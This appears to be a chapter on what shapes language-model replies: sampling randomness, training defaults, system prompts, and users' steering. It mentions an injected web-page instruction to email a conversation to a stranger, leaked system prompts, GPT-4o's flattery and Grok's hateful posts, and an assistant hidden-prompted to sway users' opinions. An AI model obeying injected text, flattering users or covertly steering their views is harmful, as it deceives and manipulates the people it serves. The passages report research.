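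Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A model's scores depend on a huge number of such additions. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of this batch can affect how it groups the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference in their scores can reverse their order. The program then picks a different token, and the rest of the reply continues from there.

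In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues published an analysis of this problem in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. They attribute it mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who also links to their code for fixing it). The wording of a reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

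*Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with settings that should have made their outputs repeatable, and found that accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities and found that the variation was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. These differences also affect sampled text, because a slight change in probability can change which token a given random number selects.

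Engineers can prevent this, but the model runs more slowly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a way of running models that makes the computation independent of the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. It also accepts a seed for each request, so replies can be identical even with random sampling on. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), software for serving models has begun to adopt such methods. A company that runs a chat service for millions of people has little reason to accept the slowdown, since few of them would notice the benefit.

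### Prompt, model and chance compared

Forking tokens show the effect a single draw can have. Comparing the effects of random draws, the prompt and the model requires varying all three, as Haase and colleagues did in their plastic-bottle experiment of December 2025. They tested ten prompts on twelve models, which ranged from Mistral Nemo, with 12 billion weights, to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. One prompt was a plain request. Five used established strategies, such as giving an example, asking for step-by-step thinking or warning against generic ideas. The other four made small changes to the plain request, such as a paraphrase or some spelling mistakes.

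An automatic scorer rated the originality of each idea in the 12,000 responses from 1 to 5, and a response's score was the average for its ideas. The researchers then fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical method for dividing up variation that comes from several sources:

Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

Y is the score of run r of prompt p on language model m, and μ is the overall average. The term αₘ is how far model m tends to score above or below that average, and βₚ is the same for prompt p. The term (αβ)ₘₚ accounts for prompts that suit particular models better than others, and ε is the remaining difference between one run and the next. Each of these last four terms has a variance, and its share is that variance divided by the sum of all four variances.

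| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Language model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt suiting the model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The percentages for originality are precise, with margins of under one point either way. Those for the number of ideas are less precise, and the figure for repeated runs could be anywhere from 29% to 39%. These margins cover only how much the results would vary if the same models wrote another 12,000 responses to the same prompts. With other prompts or models, the shares could be very different.

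Three of the ten prompts clearly raised originality: one called the model the most creative person on the planet, one told it to think across fields such as art and survival, and one warned against generic ideas. The four small changes made no significant difference. If all ten prompts had been paraphrases, the prompt's share would have been far smaller. If the variance from prompts were a tenth as large and everything else stayed the same, the prompt's share would fall from 36% to 5%, and the share for repeated runs would rise from 11% to 16%, even though the random draws would be the same.

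The choice of models matters just as much. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 gave more than 150 ideas per response on average, and Gemini 3 Pro gave about 14. Such differences account for much of the 51%, but they don't affect someone who always uses the same model. For that person, we can exclude the variation between models and count how well the prompt suits the model as part of the prompt's effect. On average, the prompt then accounts for 82% of the variation in originality and repeated runs for 18%. For the number of ideas, the shares are 31% and 69%.

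The figures also depend on scoring whole responses. The average response contained nearly 50 ideas, so random differences between ideas partly average out. A user who asked for a single idea would see more variation from one run to the next than the 11% suggests. Haase and colleagues note that server load and unannounced changes to a service may contribute to that share, along with random sampling. They expect different figures for code or mathematics.

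*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), a study of value surveys, shows how much the task can matter. Nguyen and Ahmad asked twelve models ten questions about topics such as religion and national pride. For each model and question, they added the spread across random seeds to the spread across 30 differently worded instructions, then divided the sum by the spread between models. In 49 of 117 cases the result was above 1, meaning that seeds and wording together outweighed the differences between models. Most models varied only modestly from seed to seed. Nguyen and Ahmad counted the effect of wording as noise because they wanted to know a model's values, but someone trying to get original ideas would count it as influence.

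Haase and colleagues conclude from the variation between runs that a user who dislikes a response may not need a new prompt and can send the same one again. If Anna's prompt gives a dry verse three times in ten, five tries will produce at least one 83% of the time.

None of these shares applies to a single reply. A prompt that accounts for 36% of the variation across 12,000 responses didn't determine 36% of each one. In the story about the door, changing only the prompt turned "man" into "letter", and so did changing only the random numbers. Either change was enough, so there is no sensible way to say how much of that word came from the prompt and how much from the numbers.

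## What the model and unseen instructions fill in

In the story about the old woman at the door, random draws determined whether "letter", "man" or "fox" appeared, but the model's weights had made those words candidates. The user's opening also doesn't specify the century, whether the story is a comedy, or what the old woman wants. The finished story will settle most of these details with very little input from the user.

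### Defaults from training

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, fits the model's probabilities to the way real texts continue. When a prompt leaves something unstated, the model therefore tends to supply whatever is usual in that kind of text. If the prompt is in English and the past tense, the continuation nearly always is too. If Anna asks for a verse for her father's birthday and doesn't mention rhyme, the verse will probably rhyme, because most birthday verses do.

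A single word in a prompt can add several features that the user didn't spell out. Someone who asks for a sonnet will normally get fourteen lines, a rhyme scheme and quite possibly a poem about love. A user who knows the form has in effect requested the fourteen lines, but the same prompt also produces them for a user who thinks "sonnet" is just a grander word for "poem".

Assistant training changes these defaults. The helpful character that Marks and colleagues describe has its own habits of tone and layout, which users get without asking. For example, the model may add a cheerful sentence before Anna's verse.

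### How much assistant training narrows the range

Assistant training also makes replies more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp( H(Y | x) / N )

Y stands for the replies the model might give to prompt x, and N for their length in tokens. H is the entropy of the replies, which rises as probability spreads more evenly over more possibilities. For a single token, H is −Σ p ln p. With the probabilities from the story, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, H is 0.90 and B is about 2.5, so the model's choice is about as open as one between two and a half equally likely words. If the probabilities were 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, B would be about 1.2.

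The researchers sampled 50 replies to each prompt from base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks ranging from exam questions to short stories. The assistant versions generally had a branching factor two to five times lower. At the start of a reply, the difference could be as large as 12 for a base version and 1.2 for an assistant version. Model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt all had less effect than whether the model was a base or assistant version.

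A branching factor of 1.2 still leaves room for variety. Over 100 tokens, it gives 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, equally likely replies, though many will differ only in phrasing. A factor of 3 would give about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

The range usually narrows further as a reply goes on, even in base models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the opening stretch of the text with random tokens and let the model continue. The range widened sharply, then narrowed again as the model added more of its own text. They conclude that the range narrows mainly because the model is continuing what it has already written, while assistant training makes the range narrower overall. Bad news partway through a task, such as an event that ruined part of a plan, also widened the range, but less so in models with heavier assistant training.

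Sampling settings matter less when a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. On science and engineering questions, the base version of Llama 3 70B scored 78% with cautious settings and 63.5% with a higher temperature and no trimming of unlikely tokens. The same change lowered the assistant version's score only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

Yang and colleagues suspect that assistant training mostly steers the model onto predictable paths that the base model already had. In one test, the base version of Llama 3 70B wrote the replies, but a smaller assistant model supplied the next word whenever the base model gave no word a high probability. Most of these supplied words came early in the reply, and the branching factor dropped after them. An opening such as "Sure" may be enough to steer the rest of the reply.

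The stage of assistant training that contributes most to the narrowing differs between models. In one series of models, training on example replies lowered the branching factor for stories from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on people's preferences between replies lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17. In another model, OLMo-2 13B, the preference stage had the larger effect. These are older open models, and companies train their assistants in different ways, so the figures may not apply to current commercial models.

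### Similar answers from different models

The branching factor can't distinguish a new idea from a new wording of an old one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared the meanings of models' replies. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 replies to each from more than 70 models. A program converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical texts.

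In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as close, averaging from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

In the study's best-known example, the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The replies formed two groups on a two-dimensional plot. Replies in the larger group compared time to a river, and those in the smaller group compared it to a weaver.

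In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They had Claude Fable 5 label what each reply compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. The weaver appeared in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were many rarer comparisons. The replies therefore did not fall into two groups, as had been described, but the river did dominate. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried.

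Their more serious objection is to the baseline that made a similarity of 0.8 look so high. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two replies to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Models do seem to repeat ideas, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

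Neither study shows whether people would be more varied. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

Repetition also differs between models. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs, while 99.5% of the ideas from GPT-5.1 were unique in their wording. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in originality in that experiment.

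Users can move a model away from its default. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that the labelling model could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. A user also needs a reason to reword the request, and someone who asks once and gets a river can't tell that most other people would have got one too.

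### A rhyme chosen before the line

Bigelow and colleagues suggested that a model may settle what happens in a story only as it samples each token. But the model can settle some of it earlier, at least in rhyming verse.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

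The researchers changed this activity to check that it affected the line. When they suppressed the part that represented "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added activity for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. The words before the ending changed too. The "rabbit" line uses a comparison, while the "habit" line calls the man's hunger "a powerful habit".

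The researchers then added activity for "rabbit" or "green" inside the model as it wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. They found signs of a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed the rest or because the model doesn't always plan.

Anthropic's method takes a lot of resources, and outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler one on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They had a model process many lines of verse from two rhyme groups, such as words ending in "-ing" and words ending in "-ight", and calculated the average difference between the two groups in the model's internal activity at the end of the lines. They then added this difference to the model's activity at the end of a new first line and let it write the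 second.

Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers added activity associated with "-ight" at a single token before the second line began, the model instead wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Both the last word and the words leading up to it changed.

In another test, they took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply the missing word. With no first line to rhyme with, every model still chose a word from the original rhyme group more often than by chance. The rest of the line must therefore have made that rhyme more likely. Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in short answers to questions, where the planned noun affected whether the model wrote "a" or "an" before it.

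These experiments show that a model can compute part of its answer well before the tokens appear. By the time the program draws the first token of the second line, the model already favours certain endings. A user who supplies the line about the carrot makes "rabbit" likely without having thought of a rabbit. A line of verse is much shorter than an essay, though, and the experiments don't show that a model works out an argument in advance.

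### Measuring the user's share

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, proposed a way to put a number on how much of a text comes from the user. It uses information theory, which measures how surprising something is. The information in a text y, in bits, is

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is the probability that the model would produce the text without the user's input. A text with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. I(y | x) is the same quantity when the model has the user's input x. The drop from one to the other is the information that the input shares with the output, and dividing it by the total gives the human share:

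human share = [ I(y) − I(y | x) ] / I(y)

Suppose a verse carries 200 bits without the prompt and 150 bits given the prompt. The prompt accounts for the other 50 bits, so the human share is 50 / 200, or 25%. A 50-bit drop means the prompt made this exact verse 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times more likely.

The other 150 bits come from randomly drawing tokens according to the probabilities the model gives them. In the story about the door, drawing "letter" (probability 0.60) adds 0.7 bits, and drawing "fox" (probability 0.10) adds 3.3 bits. A reply's total is the sum over all its tokens. Nobody chose the tokens that were drawn, though the model's training determined which tokens were available and how likely each was.

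To test the measure, Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, paper abstracts and patent abstracts. They gave a model either the full human text to polish or just a summary, a title or a subject of a few words. For news articles written by Llama 3, the average human share was 85% when the model polished the full text, 56% when it worked from a summary and 31% when it had only a subject. For poems, the share was also highest for polishing, lower for a summary and lowest for a title.

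The human share depends on how long the output is compared with the input. It was 85% for paper abstracts written from a summary and 56% for news articles. The summaries of abstracts were about half as long as the abstracts, while the news summaries averaged 78 words for articles of more than 500. Asking for longer texts from the same title lowered the human share. Raising the temperature also lowered it, because random sampling then added more information.

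The word "human" could mislead here because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries in this experiment. The 56% measures how much information the input supplied, regardless of who wrote it.

The measure also leaves out what the user intended. Suppose "Time is a river" carries 20 bits on its own, and a model gives it a probability of 0.8 when someone asks for a metaphor about time. Given the prompt, the sentence carries only 0.3 bits, so the human share is over 98%, even if the user never thought of a river. The formula counts everything the prompt makes predictable as the user's contribution, including the model's defaults. If assistant training makes the replies to a prompt more alike, the user's share can rise without extra effort from the user.

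Conversely, when Xie and colleagues added instructions to write the news articles in a formal, informal, vivid or objective style, the scores hardly changed. Yet such an instruction can affect every sentence of an article, and it may be what the user cares about most. Anna's request for a dry verse is an instruction of this kind. Xie and colleagues warn that their measure shouldn't stand in for creativity or originality.

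The same text can also come from very different prompts, since a user could paste in a finished poem and ask the model to repeat it. When the prompt is unknown, the researchers estimate the smallest human share that could plausibly explain the text. They limit how surprising a text can be, per token, to a model that has seen the prompt. Any information above that limit must have come from the person.

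Three annotators read 1,500 pairs of texts with their prompts and judged which text in each pair had the greater human contribution. Their judgments matched the estimates about 93% of the time. But the annotators were following instructions to judge by the share of information, and the researchers chose pairs whose scores clearly differed. The result shows that people can apply the definition, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would have chosen it themselves.

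### System prompts

The formula has a term for the user's input but none for text that someone else adds. A company that runs a chat service usually puts a system prompt at the start of the context, and it applies throughout the conversation. Some services also store details from earlier conversations and add them to new ones, so a reply can depend on something the user typed months ago and has forgotten.

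Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts, some published by companies and many taken from public collections that include leaked ones. The nine that Anthropic had published averaged nearly 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 words, compared with around twenty words in Anna's request. The prompts covered the model's role, its tone, the tools it could use, what it should refuse and which values it should express. Some were for general chatbots, but most set a model up for a single job, such as teaching German to beginners.

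When instructions conflict, an assistant model should prioritize the rules of the company that developed it, then the instructions of the operator (the business that builds a service on the model), and then the user's requests. Operators can't override the company's rules, and neither can users, even on the many services that let them set a style or write standing instructions.

If a system prompt forbids copyrighted content and a user asks for a picture of Mario and Luigi rescuing Princess Peach, the model should refuse. Material the model fetches, such as a web page, ranks below the user. If a page about basketball scores contains an instruction to email the conversation to a stranger, the model should ignore the instruction and report the score.

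The model receives all of this as text in one context and has to learn the ranking in training, so it doesn't always follow the ranking. Most companies keep their system prompts confidential and tell their models never to reveal them. People have extracted many of them anyway, and one public collection had nearly 66,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by July 2025.

A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, without retraining the model. In April 2025, users complained that GPT-4o had become too flattering. OpenAI said it changed the system prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". Users could then get a less flattering reply to the same prompt.

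xAI's edits to Grok show how specific such changes can be. In July 2025, the chatbot produced racist and hateful posts in public. xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so anyone can look up what it changed that month. On 9 July it deleted a line that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Three days later it added a similar line that allowed such claims. On 15 July it told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. The record doesn't show how much of Grok's behaviour came from any one line.

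Other changes attract less attention. Within a few months, Anthropic's published system prompts for Claude went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic versions. A novelist whose usual prompt stopped working as a result could easily have blamed its wording or the model instead of the system prompt.

### What users know and want

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 users of AI systems. About 43% said they knew about system prompts, 45% had suspected that something like them existed, and 12% had been unaware of them. Nearly 80% used AI at least several times a week, so the general public may know less.

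All but two participants named some benefit of system prompts, most often safety or accuracy. But 84% also saw risks, and they worried most that a company might build a biased view of the world into the answers. One participant feared that companies would steer answers to their own advantage.

About 89% of respondents wanted to know at least something about the system prompt, although 73% accepted that publishing it could create security risks. Only 27% wanted to see the full text, and 23% preferred a summary. The most popular times to receive this information were when users first used a service, after the system prompt changed, and whenever they looked in the settings.

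A smaller majority, 79%, wanted some influence over the instructions themselves, but only 8% chose unrestricted editing. More chose setting preferences (20%) or picking from ready-made options (15%), though both would leave most of the wording to the company.

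## Revising, choosing and being influenced

Most users who dislike the first reply try again. Anna, whose prompt produces a dry verse about three times in ten, may get a verse about golden years instead, add "no sentiment at all" to her request and resubmit it. Seeing what the model did with her first wording ought to help her revise it. Testing whether it does is hard, because a researcher has to know what she wanted and whether the model could have written it.

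### Copying the model's own output

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, found a way around both problems. They begin by splitting the user's disappointment into two parts:

r(ideal) − r(result) = [ r(ideal) − r(best) ] + [ r(best) − r(result) ]

Here r is how much the user values an output, "ideal" is the best output imaginable, "best" is the best one the model can produce, and "result" is what the user ends up with. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. If a perfect verse would be worth 10 to Anna, the model's best possible verse 9 and the verse she gets 6, then the model's limits cost her one point and the difficulty of steering it costs her three. Steerability is how close real users come to an output that the model is able to produce. (The "reachable" in the paper's title means what people actually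 manage to get, which is narrower than the control-theory sense.)

In the test, researchers show someone an output from a model and ask them to get the same model to produce it again. The person knows the goal, and the model can produce the output because it already has. The producibility gap is therefore zero, and any remaining difference between the new output and the original is a failure of steering.

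Vafa and colleagues mainly tested image generators, ten of them, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. They had 277 people try to copy 554 images. Participants could write five prompts for each image and saw the result after each one. Other people compared the copies with the originals and rated 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They said they would be very unsatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%.

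Poor descriptions explain only part of this. For 54% of first attempts and 62% of fifth attempts, judges thought the user's prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made. In those cases the user had described the right things and the model had not followed the prompt.

Revision helped only modestly. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first in 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The rate ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Luma's Photon-flash.

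### Rewriting without seeing the goal

People who revise a prompt may be learning how the model responds, or they may just be getting more chances at a good result. If the images from five successive prompts were equally good on average, the fifth would be better than the first 50% of the time, but the best of the five would be better than the first 80% of the time, because the first has a one in five chance of being the best. A user who remembers the best attempt would therefore usually see progress, even without having learned anything.

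To estimate how much of the improvement was of this kind, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first prompt from each of 100 human attempts, without the goal or any of the images, and had it write several versions with more detail. A program then compared the resulting images with the goal and kept the best score. With as many rewrites as the person had made, GPT-4o achieved 52% of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%.

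About half of users' improvement could have come from changing the prompt without seeing the goal or the model's mistakes. But GPT-4o had instructions to add detail when it made these blind rewrites, and more detailed prompts may produce closer copies in general. Each rewrite also came with new random draws, and the researchers didn't compare it with resending the first prompt unchanged. The obvious explanation for the other half of the improvement is that people could see the goal and the model's mistakes.

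Letting users choose the seed, which sets the random numbers a generator uses, didn't help them match a goal image. In a separate survey, users of eight of the image generators could set the seed as well as the prompt, so they could keep a seed that had given a promising style. Their average similarity to the goal was 0.674, against 0.672 for users who couldn't set the seed. People copied images more closely when the researchers limited one generator to a single seed, the one that had produced the goal. But the restricted model could produce fewer images and came less close to pictures made by other generators, so a model can become easier to steer while becoming less useful.

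### Evidence that users do learn

Two earlier experiments give a more favourable picture of revision. In *ArtWhisperer*, an online game, Vodrahalli and Zou (2023) had about 2,250 players try to copy 191 target images with Stable Diffusion. The game fixed the random seed, so any change in the image came from the prompt, and it showed a similarity score out of 100 after every attempt. Over 51,026 attempts, a single revision raised the score 48.6% of the time, left it about the same 10.2% of the time and lowered it the rest of the time, but the average score rose from 51.9 on the first prompt to 70.3 on the last.

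These results are compatible because players could recover from a failed revision. They could see their earlier prompts and scores, return to a better prompt and change something else. They could also stop when they were happy with their score, which inflates the scores of last attempts. The average gain therefore combines the effects of better prompts and selective stopping without separating them.

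Vodrahalli and Zou measure steerability as the expected number of attempts needed to score above 80. They sort scores into five bands and count how often players move from each band to each other band. If Pᵢⱼ is the share of attempts in band i that lead to band j, the expected number of further attempts from band i is

Tᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ Tⱼ

with T set to zero for the top band. The 1 counts the next attempt, and the sum averages over where it might lead. By this measure, players found pictures of cities and nature easier to copy than art and fantasy. Most players also kept making small changes to their first prompt even when it was doing badly, although different players reached high scores with very different prompts.

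Stronger evidence of learning comes from Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they randomly assigned 1,893 people to DALL-E 2 or one of two versions of DALL-E 3, without saying which, and asked them to copy an image in ten tries. They scored each prompt by the average of ten images, so that lucky draws would mostly cancel out. People with DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3, which let them divide the improvement in two:

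ΔQ = M + P

Running prompts written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3 raised the results by 0.0084 on a similarity scale. Users gained another 0.0079 by writing prompts for DALL-E 3 itself, so changes in the prompts accounted for nearly half of the total gain. The DALL-E 3 group wrote prompts that were 24% longer than the DALL-E 2 group's, and the difference grew with each attempt. Their prompts did no better on DALL-E 2 than the ones people had written for it.

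Users had evidently learned something about the model they were using, without knowing its name. But the total difference between the two groups, from the model and prompts combined, was only about a fifth of a standard deviation. This evidence suggests that what people learn in ten tries makes little difference compared with the ordinary variation between prompts.

The remaining participants used DALL-E 3 with its usual setting, in which GPT-4 rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. Users couldn't see the rewriting. It reduced DALL-E 3's advantage by 58%, because GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning. A user who carefully changed one phrase couldn't tell whether that phrase had reached the image model.

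### Steering text

Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller test on five language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style, and 62 people tried to get it to reproduce 118 of these rewrites. They could see the original headline and the rewrite, but their instructions couldn't include any word that appeared only in the rewrite, because then they could have told the model to repeat it.

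Raters were very satisfied with the results about 17% of the time. The last headline beat the first in 47% of comparisons, with a standard error of three points, so revision gave no reliable gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at 59% and GPT-4o worst at 40%, but the margins are about six points for each model, so these differences may not mean much.

One participant's attempts show how revision can go wrong. The target headline was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant asked for something like a sceptical scientific article, and the model's first try was quite close, "Recent Analysis Suggests Novel Patterns in Gandolfini Heir's Artistic Evolution: A Critical Examination". The participant then kept every instruction and added requests at the end for a more artistic first half, then a less scientific tone, then plainer words.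 The fifth headline, "A New Voice in Artistic Lineage: Michael Gandolfini Explores Depths of Character", included his first name but no longer mentioned a critical analysis. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when a program corrected a model's formality and the next reply overshot.

The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and today's may follow instructions much more closely. The ban on goal words also made the task harder than ordinary writing, since a real user who wants "progeny" in a headline can ask for it. Participants had to match a single example, while most people who want a headline would accept many different ones. The blind-rewriting test covered only images. Headlines did not improve on average from the first attempt to the last, so there was no gain for blind rewriting to explain.

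### Choosing among drafts

A user can also steer by asking for several drafts and keeping one. Choosing one of n drafts conveys at most log₂ n bits, and it reaches that limit when all the drafts are equally likely to be chosen. Choosing the 200-bit verse from eight drafts would therefore add at most 3 bits to the 50 that the prompt contributed. If seven of the drafts were hopeless and anyone would take the eighth, the choice would convey almost nothing about this user.

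Still, those few bits may be the ones the user cares about. Anna's chance of getting at least one dry verse, 83% with five tries, rises to 94% with eight drafts, and she only has to pick it out. (Whether choosing also makes her the verse's author is a matter for copyright law.)

Choosing among drafts works badly when the wanted feature is rare. If only one verse in a thousand made the joke she had in mind, eight drafts would contain it less than 1% of the time, and she would need about 700 for an even chance. If the joke were half as common, she would have to read about twice as many drafts. Drafts from an assistant model also tend to resemble each other, so eight of them may offer less choice than eight unrelated drafts would.

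### Choosing images instead of rewriting prompts

Vafa and colleagues directly compared rewriting a prompt with choosing between images, in a study of 500 people using an older image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Everyone started with a written prompt. Some people then revised it. The others kept the same prompt, and in each round the program showed them two variations on the current image. They could choose one of these or keep the current image.

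This kind of generator turns a block of random noise, z, into a picture. To make a variation, the program mixes in some fresh noise, ε:

z′ = [ (1 − s) z + s ε ] / √( s² + (1 − s)² )

The larger s is, the more the picture changes. The denominator keeps the overall strength of the noise constant. In one version of the method, the researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to learn how large the changes should be in each round. The training used 60,000 simulated sessions in which a program stood in for the user and always picked the image closest to the goal.

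The goals were either varied scenes or abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. Each gain below is the increase in similarity to the goal from the first image to the last.

| Method | Scenes: average gain | Scenes: last beats first | Tiles: average gain | Tiles: last beats first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing images | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
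| Choosing images, trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

Choosing among three pictures in each of four rounds conveys at most 4 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3 bits. A rewritten prompt can convey many times more information, yet it changed the image less. The information in a prompt is of little use if the model doesn't respond to it, and choosing a picture doesn't depend on how the model responds to a description.

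The comparison favours choosing in one respect. People who were choosing could keep the current image if a suggestion was worse, but people who were rewriting had their last attempt counted even if an earlier one was better. The method also needs access to the noise inside the generator, which a commercial service may not give.

*DimSteer* (2026) describes a related system for text that works out stylistic dimensions along which a reply could vary and gives the user a slider for each, so the user doesn't have to think of the dimensions or describe them.

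### What one-click variations do to exploration

Making variations easy to get may discourage people from writing new prompts. In *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI*, Torricelli, Martino and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 145,000 prompts from the first month of two image services. On the Stable Diffusion channel of the chat platform Discord in August 2022, users had to send a prompt for every image. On Pick-a-Pic in January 2023, users saw two images and clicked the better one, and the service replaced the other with a new image from the same prompt.

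The researchers matched each of Pick-a-Pic's 992 users with a Stable Diffusion user who had been about equally active. The Pick-a-Pic users wrote an average of 8.7 different prompts, compared with 58 for the Stable Diffusion users. Pick-a-Pic prompts were also shorter and stayed about the same length over time, while Stable Diffusion prompts grew longer as users gained experience. Of the Stable Diffusion users, 63% changed topic at least half the time. Almost all Pick-a-Pic users did so less than a fifth of the time, and 26% never did. Pick-a-Pic users took four to eight steps to move as far from a starting prompt as a Stable Diffusion user typically moved in one.

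Some of this follows from how clicks are counted. Each click of the button on Pick-a-Pic counts as sending the same prompt again, so anyone who uses it will appear to explore less. That can't explain why the prompts were shorter, but differences between the services might. Pick-a-Pic existed partly to collect ratings, and people who like writing long prompts may have preferred Discord. The study shows an association, but testing whether the button changed users' behaviour would require an experiment that added it for half the users of one service.

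If the button does have this effect, whether it matters depends on the user's goal. Clicking may help someone with a definite picture in mind reach it faster, but someone looking for ideas will see many versions of their first one.

### When the suggestions change the writer

In the copying experiments, the goal stayed on the screen, but Anna's goal is only in her head and can change while she reads. After four verses about golden years, she may decide that a little sentiment is fine for a seventieth birthday. The gap between what she wants and what she gets has then closed partly because what she wants has changed.

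Researchers have measured such movement most directly in people's opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3-based writing assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue in favor of social media when helping one group and against it when helping the other.

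In early trials, when a participant argued strongly against the intended view, the model's suggestions took the participant's side. The researchers then had the program insert another hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. Even so, only 62% of the suggestions that completed a participant's unfinished sentence took the intended side, compared with 86% of those that were whole sentences.

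People with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue in their posts that it was good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Yet participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5% whole from the model. The effect was largest among those who finished quickly, but it persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on about five sentences.

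In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone and 26% of those with the critical assistant. The effects were small by the usual standards, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, but they came from a single task of about six minutes.

Few participants noticed. When the assistant argued against their own view, 30% disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when it agreed with them. About 20% of those it argued against and 34% of those it agreed with thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

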